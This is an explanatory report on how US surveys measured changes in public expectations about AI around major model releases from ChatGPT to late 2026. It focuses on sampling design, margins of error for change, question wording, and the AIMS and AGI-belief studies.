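# How public expectations about AI changed around major model releases

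## The releases and the surveys

Public expectations about artificial intelligence (AI) are ordinary people's beliefs about what AI systems can do, what they will be able to do later and what effects they will have. "AI will leave the country with fewer jobs" is an expectation. Excitement about AI is a feeling, and wanting the government to regulate it is a policy preference. Pollsters often ask about all of these in one questionnaire, which makes them easy to confuse. Researchers began surveying people about AI before most people had used it. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies that ran between 2014 and 2023, but still reports a shortage of high-quality tracking studies that would show how opinion changed.

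Interest in changes in public expectations about AI grew after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. This was a landmark release, meaning the public launch of an AI model or product that much of the general public hears about. It and later launches raise three questions. What changed in people's beliefs between the months before a release and the months after? Did the release cause the change, or did something else that happened around the same time? Do people correctly remember what they believed before?

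Surveying different people at two dates can show much of what changed in public expectations. Finding out who changed their mind requires surveying the same people again. To test how well people remember their earlier views, a researcher must also ask them what they answered before and compare that with their recorded answers. Most of the before-and-after evidence on AI comes from different people at each date. Few studies returned to the same respondents, and none seems to have asked people to recall an earlier recorded view of AI.

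### The releases

HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025) describes ChatGPT as more sophisticated than the earlier assistants Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant, and reports that it soon set records for growth. The list below runs from ChatGPT's launch to the strongest public models of autumn 2026.

- 30 November 2022, ChatGPT. Anyone could put a question in everyday language, free of charge, and get a fluent written reply.
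- 14 March 2023, GPT-4. Subscribers to the paid version of ChatGPT got a stronger model, better at long instructions and exam-style questions.
- 13 May 2024, GPT-4o. OpenAI gave people without a subscription a model of roughly GPT-4's strength, which could also interpret pictures.
- 20 January 2025, DeepSeek-R1. The Chinese company DeepSeek offered a free model that worked through a problem in writing before answering, with the working open to view.
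- 7 August 2025, GPT-5. All ChatGPT users, paying or not, got a system that switched automatically between quick answers and longer reasoning.
- 9 June 2026, Claude Fable 5. The company Anthropic built it for jobs that last days. Less than three months earlier, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had thought a model of this class too disruptive for more than a handful of organisations. Access later failed for a time before Anthropic restored it.
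- 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra. Selected organisations got it first, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days", according to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. It can operate the same applications that people use at work, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains.
- 13 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon. Google had shown the model a fortnight before. Now subscribers to its AI Pro and Ultra plans could use it in the Gemini app and in Search, with a promise of better writing and more direct answers, as Oberoi (2026) described in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*.
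- 9 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's paying users could hand it a loosely defined technical problem and leave it to work for days, checking its own results, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.
- 10 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, announced Google's stronger model for consumers as well as for developers, businesses and scientists.
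- 17 November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI aimed it at demanding professional work and released a cheaper companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, for everyday use. Both went to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, as Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

ChatGPT is plainly a landmark release, but not all of the others are in the strict sense. The case is weaker for the autumn 2026 models because most of them went to subscribers, and many other people may know them only from the news, if at all. Five of the launches also fall within eleven weeks, so a poll about AI in December 2026 comes after all five.

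### Fresh samples and panels

Pollsters track changes in opinion by repeating a survey, and each round is called a wave. In a repeated cross-section, they ask a new sample of people the same questions in every wave. In a panel, the same people answer more than once. A tracker is a survey repeated on a regular schedule, often weekly or monthly and usually with new respondents.

The difference matters more than it may seem to. Take an invented group of 100 people. Before a release, 40 of them say that AI will be able to do their job within ten years, and 60 say it will not. After the release the totals are 40 and 60 again. Here is one way that could have come about:

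| | Yes after | No after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes before | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| No before | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total after | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Fifteen people began to expect that AI could take over their work, and fifteen others stopped expecting it. The net change, which is the difference between the two waves in the share who give a particular answer, is therefore zero. The gross change, which is the share of people who switched in either direction, is 30%.

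A panel survey asks the same people each time, so it can show how many changed their answer in each direction. A survey that draws new people each time gives only the totals, which are compatible with many different amounts of switching. If the share saying yes is 40% in both surveys, it's possible that nobody switched, or that everyone who first said yes moved to no while an equal number moved to yes. In the second case the gross change, meaning the share of people who changed their answer, is 80%. In general, if a share *p* gives an answer before and a share *q* gives it after, the gross change is at least the gap between *p* and *q*, and at most *p* + *q* or 2 − *p* − *q*, whichever is smaller. A rise from 40% to 52% could therefore mean that anywhere from 12% to 92% of people changed their answer.

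### Random samples and volunteers

How people are chosen for a survey matters as much as how often they answer. In a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random from a source that covers nearly the whole population. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation in Washington, recruits for its standing panel this way. It draws addresses at random from the US Postal Service's master list and asks the adult with the next birthday in each household to take part. People can't volunteer to join, according to Pew's *The American Trends Panel*.

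In an opt-in sample, people volunteer, typically by signing up to a website that offers small rewards for answering surveys. Pollsters then weight the answers, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. They weight random samples too, since some groups answer less readily than others. Weighting can only correct for differences that the pollster knows about and has measured. Roser (2026) gives an example in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. In an opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to its random panel.

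People who sign up for online surveys are probably more comfortable with technology than other people, which is a particular concern when the surveys are about AI. Opt-in surveys can still measure change if the resulting bias is the same in every wave, because it then cancels out when one wave is subtracted from another. But that assumption could fail just when a new product changes who spends time online.

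### How large a change has to be

Even perfectly random samples give slightly different figures, because each includes different people. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the typical size of this variation, called the standard error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,100 people and a share near 50%, it is 1.5 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error, about 3 points either way, which covers the chance variation in 19 out of 20 samples.

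That is the margin newspapers print, and it is the wrong one for judging change. A difference between two waves contains the error of both. The two errors are independent, so their squares add:

√(0.25/1,100 + 0.25/1,100) ≈ 2.1 points, and 1.96 × 2.1 ≈ 4.2 points.

With two samples of 1,100, chance could easily produce a move from 48% to 51%, while a move from 48% to 53% probably reflects a real shift. For shares near 10%, the margin of error on the change falls to about 2.5 points. The political scientist Charles Franklin noted in *The 'Margin of Error' for Differences in Polls* (2002) that nearly all polls report the margin for a single figure, although readers often want to know about a difference. Surveying the same people again usually narrows the margin on a change.

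Weighting widens the margin of error, because a sample in which some respondents count for more than others is less precise than a simple random sample of the same size. The polling firm Langer Research warns that many published polls leave this effect out of their margins. Pew Research Center (2021) included it and reported a margin of 2.1 points for a survey of 5,109 people, where a simple random sample of that size would have had about 1.4. The survey was about as precise as a simple random sample of 2,200 people. If weighting widened the margins of the two samples of 1,100 by the same proportion, the margin on the change would grow from 4.2 points to about 6.4.

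Changes in a gap require even more caution. Pew Research Center gives the example of a candidate whose lead grows from 5 points in one poll to 8 in the next. Each candidate's share has a margin of error of 3 points, and the lead in each poll has a margin of 6. Adding the squares as before gives a margin of about 8.5 points on the change in the lead, so the apparent gain of 3 could easily be due to chance. Similar caution applies to headlines about a widening gap between people who worry about AI and people who welcome it. Anyone who compares twenty questions across two waves should expect about one change to be statistically significant at the 95% level by chance.

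This calculation doesn't account for errors from question wording or from missing people the sample could never reach. It also assumes random selection, so it has no firm basis for an opt-in sample.

### The main survey series

Five American series supply much of the evidence on how opinion has moved.

| Series | Who runs it | AI questions since | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | Pew Research Center | 2021 | Random: members of its own panel |
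| Gallup | The polling company Gallup, with Bentley University | 2023 | Random: members of its own panel |
| Quinnipiac | Quinnipiac University, Connecticut | 2025 | Random: calls to randomly generated phone numbers |
| YouGov | The polling company YouGov, partly for *The Economist* | 2023 | Opt-in: volunteers from its online panel |
| AIMS (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey) | Sentience Institute, a non-profit research group | 2021 | Opt-in: online volunteers, balanced to match the census |

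The word "panel" in the table can mislead, because Pew's published trend on AI does not track the same people from year to year. Pew keeps about 10,000 people on its list, replaces those who leave, and often invites only some of them to a given survey. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) covers the 2021 to 2026 results of Pew's yearly question on whether AI makes people more concerned or more excited. Some people may well have answered in several years, but the trend compares each year's weighted total with the next, which makes it a repeated cross-section.

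The series also differ in how small a change they can detect. According to Roser, Pew surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and Quinnipiac surveyed 1,397 in March. Between two waves of those sizes, a change near the 50% mark would have to exceed roughly 3.6 points for Pew and 5.7 for Quinnipiac to be unlikely to be due to chance. These thresholds assume that the margins of error widen by the same factor as in Pew's 2021 survey.

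Gallup's 2026 wave ran from 4 to 11 May, before any of that year's launches on the list above. Pew's ran from 22 to 28 June, two weeks after Claude Fable 5 and more than two months before GPT-6 Astra. Neither survey can show any effect of the autumn models. Quinnipiac polled on AI in September, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) draws on a poll of 18 to 21 September, about two weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out and before the other four autumn launches.

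## What a survey question about AI measures

A poll can show that a release changed people's expectations only if the pollster asked about them. Many of the best-known questions on AI are instead about how people feel, whether AI is doing harm now, whether it is advancing too fast, or what the government should do about it. Answers to those questions can change without a change in expectations, and vice versa.

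### Expectations, feelings and wishes

An expectation is a belief that events or a test could prove wrong. When stated in full, it includes an outcome, a date and how likely the person thinks the outcome is by then, such as a 70% chance that AI will have reduced the number of jobs in the United States by 2046. Beliefs about what AI can do today also count, because a test could refute them.

Pollsters rarely ask people how likely they think an outcome is. In June 2026, 71% of American adults said that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). A person who thinks job losses are slightly more likely than not gives the same answer as a person who is certain of them. On a yes-or-no question, the share answering yes could rise by ten points if ten people in a hundred went from 48% sure to 52% sure, but it wouldn't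 change if all hundred went from 60% to 95%.

The examples below, in shortened form, all come from one questionnaire, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152 August 2024 Final Questionnaire* (2025).

| Question | What the answer expresses | What could prove the answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Would AI today do better or worse than people whose job is to make a medical diagnosis? | Belief about present ability | A test against doctors |
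| How likely is AI to cause major harm to humans in the next 20 years? | Forecast | Events up to 2044 |
| Does the increased use of AI make you more excited or more concerned? | Feeling | Nothing |
| How concerned are you about AI leading to job loss? | Feeling about one outcome | Nothing, though it hints at a forecast |
| Are you more concerned that the government will regulate AI too much or too little? | Policy wish, mixed with a guess about the government | Nothing, as far as the wish goes |

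Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) includes a cleaner policy question. In June 2025, 60% of respondents said AI should play no role in decisions about how to govern the country, and 35% said it should play a big role in forecasting the weather. Neither figure shows whether people think AI will do these things.

Feelings are a poor guide to expectations because people can expect the same thing and feel differently about it. A translator and a retired investor might both expect AI to do nearly all translation by 2030, but if the translator is worried and the investor is delighted, they will give opposite answers to the question about excitement and concern. People can also share a feeling and expect opposite things. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 99* (2022) shows that, among people who were more concerned than excited in 2021, 8% said their main reason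 was that AI would become too powerful and outsmart people, while 6% said it was that AI fails and makes mistakes.

Beliefs about what AI can do have changed separately from general attitudes toward it. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023 and 39% in 2026. Over the same period, the share who think AI drives a car worse than a person does fell by seven points, and the share who think it gives worse medical advice fell by five points.

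Worry about a particular outcome is closer to a forecast, but it also depends on what a person has to lose. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), half of Americans aged 65 and over expected AI to have a negative effect on jobs in the next ten years, while 8% worried about losing their own job or hours. In this age group, 73% weren't working.

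The gap between concern and forecast matters most for extreme risks. Roser cites a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026 in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and he takes it to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk. That is fair if even a small chance counts as a risk, but it doesn't follow that most Americans expect a catastrophe. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked in the spring whether everyone on earth would die if anybody built an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. 22% agreed, 50% disagreed and 28% weren't sure. The two results don't contradict each other, because this statement is much stronger than the one in the Quinnipiac question and is conditional on somebody building such a system.

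Someone who says that AI is advancing "too fast" may have no forecast in mind. The answer compares AI's speed with the speed they would prefer, and that preference may come from a feeling that laws are lagging or simply from a dislike of change. In the same spring poll, 65% said that AI was advancing too quickly and 43% said that it currently thinks and reasons worse than humans. Those shares add up to 108%, so at least 8% of respondents gave both answers. YouGov also found in May 2026 that 79% of people aged 65 and over thought AI was moving too fast, against 64% of adults under 30, but younger adults worried more about AI replacing jobs that they and their families rely on. Asking whether AI has moved faster than people expected measures something else, because the answer depends on their memory of what they used to expect.

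A survey answer about what someone wants for their own life can be mistaken for a prediction about AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) separates the two by asking participants whether AI will be as good as human doctors at managing medical treatment in 10 to 20 years, and then whether they would still want a human doctor. The Quinnipiac University Poll made the same distinction by asking people to suppose that AI had proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted a human and AI together, 14% wanted only a human and 3% wanted only AI. People who refuse an AI doctor may therefore still think highly of AI's abilities.

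### Wording and answer options

Small changes in how pollsters ask a question can move the results more than most model releases are likely to. Roser compared five American surveys from 2026, all with random samples. The share of people who gave a positive view of AI was 9% in Pew's and Gallup's surveys, which offered a middle answer, and 34% in Quinnipiac's, which did not. The middle answer probably accounts for much of this gap, but the surveys differ in other ways too.

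| Survey in 2026 | What people judged | Positive | Middle | Negative | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Their feelings about AI in daily life | 9% | 37% | 52% | 1% |
| Gallup, May | Whether AI does more good or harm | 9% | 52% | 39% | – |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | AI's effect on the US over ten years | 18% | 35% | 39% | 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Whether AI will do more good or harm in their daily lives | 34% | Not offered | 55% | 11% |

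The Annenberg survey offered a middle answer and still got twice as many positive replies as Pew or Gallup. It asked for a forecast, while Pew asked how people felt and Gallup asked about the present. Quinnipiac also used live telephone interviewers, while the others worked mostly online. To isolate the effect of the middle answer, a pollster would have to offer it to a random half of one sample. Roser's main conclusion still holds, because negative views outnumber positive ones in every survey he looked at, but the difference between two surveys' figures can't be treated as a change in opinion.

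Pew's question also makes people weigh excitement against concern. Quinnipiac asked about them separately, and 35% were at least somewhat excited while 80% were at least somewhat concerned, so at least 15% were both. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a review of surveys about AI, warns that a questionnaire can impose a trade-off between benefits and risks that respondents may not see. The order of questions and answers can also affect the results. Pew varies whether "more excited" or "more concerned" comes first to even out any advantage of being listed first.

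Two polls on the pace of AI show how an answer option can create an apparent trend. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked Americans on 9–11 May how they felt about the pace at which AI was advancing, and 71% said it was too fast. From 29 May to 1 June, it asked whether AI was advancing too quickly or too slowly, and 65% said too quickly. Each poll had a margin of error of 3.5 points, which gives a margin of about 5 points for the change between them, so the six-point drop looks real by that test.

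The early May results, however, list no "don't know" answers, while 12% chose that answer in the later poll. Among people in the later poll who picked one of the three speeds, 74% said "too quickly" (65% divided by 88%). A third poll, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), fits the same pattern.

| Poll in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure | Too fast, leaving out "not sure" |
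|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | Not listed | 71% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |

The last column assumes that undecided people would split the same way as everyone else if they had to choose, which may not be true. In the later YouGov poll, 12% were undecided. Depending on how many of them would have chosen "too quickly", the full figure could be anywhere from 65% to 77%. The 71% from early May falls inside that range, so the two polls are compatible with no change.

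### What people mean by "AI"

The same survey question about AI can measure different things in different years, because people's idea of AI has changed. In mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 119* (2023) tested whether Americans could recognise AI in everyday products. The correct answers included playlist recommendations, spam filters, fitness trackers and customer-service chatbots, and between 51% and 68% of people got each one right. Gizmodo's *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society* reported from a later Pew survey that half of American adults used AI chatbots by 2026, up from a third in the summer of 2024.

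Answers to a Pew question about contact with AI may reflect this shift. In December 2022, 44% of Americans said they interacted with AI less often than several times a week. By February 2024 the figure had risen to 50%, even though chatbots had spread and people presumably still used older AI products such as spam filters. Some may have stopped counting those products as AI once the word suggested a chatbot, but this is a guess, because Pew's question lets people decide what counts. If it is right, someone who was relaxed about AI in 2021 because they thought of playlists, and is uneasy in 2026 because they think of chatbots, may not have changed their mind about either product.

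Pew's best-known series also changed its wording early on. In November 2021 the question about excitement and concern referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and opened by defining these as programs that learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. From December 2022 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)" and moved the definition to the question just before, which asks how much people have heard about AI. The definition was still there in June 2025. In 2021 the question just before asked half of respondents whether technology had been good for society, and the other half whether science had.

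These changes probably had little effect. Between the 2021 and 2022 surveys, the "more concerned" share rose from 37% to 38%, and the "more excited" share fell from 18% to 15%. Concern rose to 52% between December 2022 and August 2023, while the question's wording and the definition before it stayed the same, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 132* (2023). Pew made a smaller change in August 2024, when it began interviewing some people by telephone instead of surveying everyone online.

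Other pollsters define AI with different examples. Quinnipiac described it in March 2026 as technology that lets computers do human tasks "such as creating text, images, and making decisions". The survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead mentioned self-driving cars, medical data and automated manufacturing. These descriptions probably bring different things to mind.

One remedy is to repeat the definition word for word, as a Swiss study did in its waves before and after ChatGPT's launch. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that the AIMS survey repeats its definitions at the top of every page where the terms appear, and that the researchers avoided naming many particular systems, such as GPT-3, that people might later forget. The researchers still expect people to interpret the terms differently as the technology and public debate change,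 and they regard this as part of the opinion they want to measure. That makes sense for tracking how the public feels about whatever it currently calls AI, but it is less helpful for finding out whether a release changed what people expect of the same thing, because someone in 2023 may picture ChatGPT despite the definition. Questions about specific tasks are probably safer, because a task such as driving a car was the same in 2026 as in 2023, whatever kind of AI people imagined doing it.

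### People who answer "don't know"

Far more people say they don't know when the pollster offers that answer. In Pew's June 2026 survey, the question about jobs included "not sure", and 14% chose it. The question about excitement and concern did not include it, and only 1% left the question blank. Some people without a view probably settled for "equally concerned and excited". *Surveys Considered Harmful?* describes this habit, known as satisficing, in which respondents give an acceptable answer without looking for the most accurate one.

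When fewer people are undecided, positive and negative shares can both rise without anyone reversing their view. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) reports that in June 2023, 35% of voters said AI programs like ChatGPT were good for America and 34% said they were bad. By December 2025, the figures were 41% and 40%, and the share who said neither or weren't sure had fallen from about 31% to about 20%. Quoting only the "good" or only the "bad" figures would hide the rise in the other.

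However, some people must have given up a favourable view. In July 2025 the same pollster found 48% saying "good" and 28% saying "bad". The "good" share then fell by seven points in five months, which is more than chance would easily produce.

Poll totals sometimes don't show whether anyone switched sides. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked in April 2025 and March 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. "More harm" rose from 44% to 55%, "more good" fell from 38% to 34%, and the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Perhaps 4% of people switched from good to harm and 7% went from no opinion to harm. But the totals would be the same if 4% went from good to no opinion and 11% went from no opinion to harm, with nobody switching directly from good to harm.

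Leaving out the undecided, as in the comparison of polls on pace, helps compare polls when only one offers "not sure" as an answer. It can mislead when people have become less certain. Pew asked in August 2024 and June 2025 whether AI would ever reach a point where people would trust it to make important decisions for them. "No" fell from 63% to 54%, "not sure" rose from 23% to 33%, and "yes" stayed at 13%. With the undecided left out, "yes" would appear to rise from 17% to 19%, even though the same share of respondents chose it both times.

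## How beliefs about AI's abilities and timing changed

Before ChatGPT, few pollsters asked people what AI could do or when it would be able to do more. The fullest American record comes from the AIMS survey, which the Sentience Institute first ran a year before ChatGPT's launch and repeated about five months after it. The institute studies attitudes to animals and artificial minds, so many of its questions concern sentience, which it defines for respondents as the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. ChatGPT was not built to be sentient, but the survey also covers reasoning, possible harm and the timing of AI advances.

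### How AIMS works

Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis surveyed 1,232 American adults in November and December 2021 for *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (2022). They repeated the survey with 1,169 adults in April and May 2023 for a 2023 report of the same title. Soon afterwards, a supplement with 1,099 more adults added questions about large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and about when more advanced AI would arrive. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports the supplement's results. Most of its new questions had no equivalent in 2021, so they can't show change.

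*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* calls AIMS a "longitudinal" study, a word researchers often use for studies that follow the same people. Sentience Institute's *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT* describes the 2023 respondents as an independent sample, so AIMS is a repeated cross-section and not a panel.

After weighting, the 2021 volunteer sample was about as precise as a simple random sample of 942 people, and the 2023 sample as one of 1,109. If the volunteer samples behaved like random ones, a share near 50% would have to change by about 4.3 percentage points between 2021 and 2023 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

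### Whether AI has a mind

Belief in sentient AI hardly changed between 2021 and 2023. The share of Americans who said that some existing AI was sentient was 18.1% in 2021 (Pauketat, 2022, *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*) and 18.8% in the spring of 2023 (*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, 2024). The 2024 paper also gives 24.2% for "no" and 39.0% for "not sure". Its three shares add up to only 82%, so the "no" figure is probably a misprint for 42.2%, which would bring the total to 100%.

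The institute ran a third wave in November and December 2024, with 1,099 adults. ChatGPT had been out for two years by then. According to *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026), 17% said that sentient AI existed, 45% said it didn't and 38% weren't sure. Views on whether AI could ever be sentient were just as steady. In 2021, 34.8% said it could and 41.5% weren't sure, compared with 35% and 40% in 2024. The 2024 figures are unweighted, but weighting would probably change them little because the sample already matched the census closely. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the institute ran another wave in 2025 but doesn't give the results.

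Most people who believed in 2023 that sentient AI already existed don't seem to have been thinking of ChatGPT. Only 10% of Americans said ChatGPT was sentient, about half the share who said some existing AI was.

Respondents also rated how much current AI has each of four mental abilities, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). The average rating rose for all four.

| Ability of current AI | 2021 | 2023 | Change | Margin of error on the change |
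|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking analytically | 62.7 | 67.1 | +4.4 | 2.1 |
| Being rational | 51.4 | 53.8 | +2.4 | 2.3 |
| Experiencing emotions | 34.3 | 36.8 | +2.5 | 2.5 |
| Having feelings | 33.7 | 36.5 | +2.8 | 2.5 |

The last column combines the standard errors that *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* gives for each wave, using the method described earlier for differences between polls. The paper treats all four rises as statistically significant. By this simpler calculation, only the rise for analytical thinking is well above the threshold for statistical significance, and the other three are at or just above it.

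This helps to explain why two analyses of the same data give different impressions. Pauketat and colleagues' 2023 report compared 93 questions and combined scores across the two waves and found nine significant changes after correcting for the number of comparisons. The later paper used a different test and found significant rises on at least 17 individual questions, ten of them about moral concern for particular kinds of AI. Both analyses found that people saw more analytical ability in AI and thought it more threatening. Whether the smaller rises are significant depends on the test used.

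Answers to another set of questions in the same survey did not change significantly between 2021 and 2023. On these questions, which used a scale from 0 to 10, people in 2023 rated the average robot 3.2 for consciousness and the average computer 3.7 for having a mind of its own. When the supplement asked about "current large language models" instead of "robots/AIs", the ratings were lower, at 57.7 for analytical thinking and 31.9 for having feelings, so people were not simply rating all AI as they would have rated ChatGPT. The comparison is loose, though, because the AIMS definition of "robots/AIs" includes virtual copies of human brains and systems that may exist only in the future.

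The clearest change was in beliefs about harm.

| AI "may be harmful to" | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Me personally | 50.7% | 58.7% |
| People in the USA | 64.5% | 70.4% |
| Future generations of people | 69.2% | 74.7% |

These percentages leave out people with no opinion, who were about one in ten in 2021. Even allowing for that, each rise is larger than its margin of error of 4 to 5 points. However, someone who thinks harm is unlikely but possible can agree with "may be harmful", so the results show that more people thought harm was possible, but not that more expected it.

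### What the researchers had predicted

Before the first wave, four of the researchers publicly registered their predictions of how people would answer. For 82 of the 86 questions, they gave an 80% credible interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true figure. If they had judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of the ranges would have contained the result.

Pauketat first counted 53 of 77 results (69%) as matching the researchers' predictions. Another 18 were higher than predicted and 6 were lower. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* later put the success rate at about 80%. Part of the difference may have arisen because two of the four researchers misunderstood what counted as agreement and left out "somewhat agree" when they made their predictions. The public credited AI with more emotion and feeling than the researchers had expected.

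The institute also asked users of Metaculus, a website where people make forecasts and see how accurate they were, to estimate the public's answers to five of the questions. The users made their estimates in March 2022, before the results came out.

| Statement or question | Median Metaculus estimate | Range of the middle half of estimates | Actual result in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could ever be sentient | 38.6% | 27–51% | 34.8% |
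| AI may be harmful to future generations | 65.7% | 53–78% | 69.2% |
| Support for a global ban on developing sentient AI | 24.4% | 13–38% | 57.7% |
| Support for legal rights for sentient AI | 14.8% | 8–25% | 37.2% |
| AI welfare is one of the most important social issues | 3.7% | 1.5–6.7% | 30.3% |

The forecasts were close on the two questions about beliefs but far too low on the three about policies and priorities. One possible reason is that people tend to agree with statements whatever their content. Pauketat and colleagues raise this possibility because the whole survey was about sentient AI. This tendency could also have raised agreement that AI may be harmful, but it wouldn't explain why agreement rose between waves unless the tendency became stronger.

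The researchers and the Metaculus users were estimating the public's views in 2021, a year before ChatGPT launched, so the accuracy of their predictions does not show whether anyone foresaw how opinion would change afterward.

### Whether a machine can match or surpass people

The sociologist Jason Jones and the computer scientist Steven Skiena, both at Stony Brook University, surveyed American adults about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they described as a computer system able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. They asked whether AGI could be built, whether it should be built and whether it should have the same rights as a person. They surveyed nearly 500 people in March 2021 and a new group of about the same size in April 2023. According to Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024), belief that AGI is possible was significantly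 stronger in 2023, as was opposition to giving it human rights. Views on whether it should be built were weakly favourable and did not change significantly.

Jones and Skiena recruited the first group through Google Surveys, which Google closed in late 2022, and the second through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. If Prolific's users were already more likely to believe in AGI, the change of platform would have produced a rise even if nobody's view had changed.

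The 2024 AIMS wave gives an idea of how large such an effect can be. Pauketat and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to their usual sample and to 1,510 Americans recruited through Prolific's "representative sample" option. The two groups gave significantly different answers on 82% of the questions.

| | Usual AIMS sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
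| Sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |
| Sentient AI is possible | 35% | 41% |

The Prolific group was more familiar with AI, less likely to think that sentient AI exists and more likely to think it possible. Age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI explained little of the difference in the attitudes the researchers examined, so weighting the Prolific answers would not have removed it. The comparison doesn't include Google Surveys, and it concerns sentience rather than general intelligence. But the six-point difference on whether sentient AI is possible is in the same direction as Jones and Skiena's result, which is a good reason to doubt that all of the rise they found was a change in public opinion.

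Jones and Skiena planned to repeat the survey in spring 2024 with the 2023 methods. That would allow a fair comparison between 2023 and 2024, but it would not fix the comparison that spans ChatGPT's launch. Jones has since built a system that surveys a few Americans every day, and it had collected 8,551 responses by the end of May 2026. However, *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) explains that the system tracks whether people want AI development to continue, which is a policy preference rather than an expectation.

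On 3 April 2023, YouGov asked Americans more directly how likely they thought AI was to eventually become more intelligent than people. One possible answer was that it already is. YouGov's series on AI began that year, so it has no figure from before ChatGPT. Because the question used the word "eventually", a person who moved their expected date from 2080 to 2030 would also give the same answer.

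Pauketat and colleagues reused the question in their 2023 supplement and counted "already is" together with "somewhat likely" and "very likely". That total can't show people moving from "likely" to "already", which seems the most likely effect of stronger models. A series tracking opinion through later releases should therefore report "already" separately. The spring 2026 YouGov poll described earlier, in which 43% said that AI currently thinks and reasons worse than humans, comes closer to doing this. But it used a different question, so the two results can't show a trend. Gallup's two questions about driving and medical advice, on which Americans' opinion of AI improved, provide firmer evidence for the period after 2023.

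### When people expected advanced AI

AIMS appears to be the only survey that asked the American public to predict when an AI development would happen both before and after ChatGPT's release. It asked how many years it would take for AI to become sentient. The median answer was 10 years in 2021 and 5 years in 2023.

The fall in the median from ten years to five overstates the change. Someone who expected sentient AI in 2031 would have answered about ten years in late 2021 and about eight in the spring of 2023. In calendar terms, the median moved from about 2031 to about 2028, which is why Pauketat and colleagues describe it as three years shorter. People also tend to guess in round numbers. If many say 5, many say 10 and hardly anyone says 7 or 8, the median can move from 10 to 5 when the share saying 5 or less rises from just under half to just over half.

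The institute's publications differ on whether this was a real change. The 2023 report says the fall was not statistically significant, but the accompanying press release says timelines were significantly shorter on two single questions. The 2023 report did find a significant rise in the estimated chance that AI will be sentient within the next 100 years. The average estimate in 2021 was 60%.

Two decisions about how to count the answers also affect the medians. First, the researchers counted people who think sentient AI already exists as answering zero years, and left out everyone who said it will never exist. Imagine 100 people, of whom 20 say "already", 25 say five years, 25 say twenty years and 30 say "never". Without the 30, the median is five years. If the 30 are counted as giving a later date than everyone else, it is twenty years. A median of five years therefore means that half of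 the people who expect sentient AI at all, not half of all Americans, expect it within five years.

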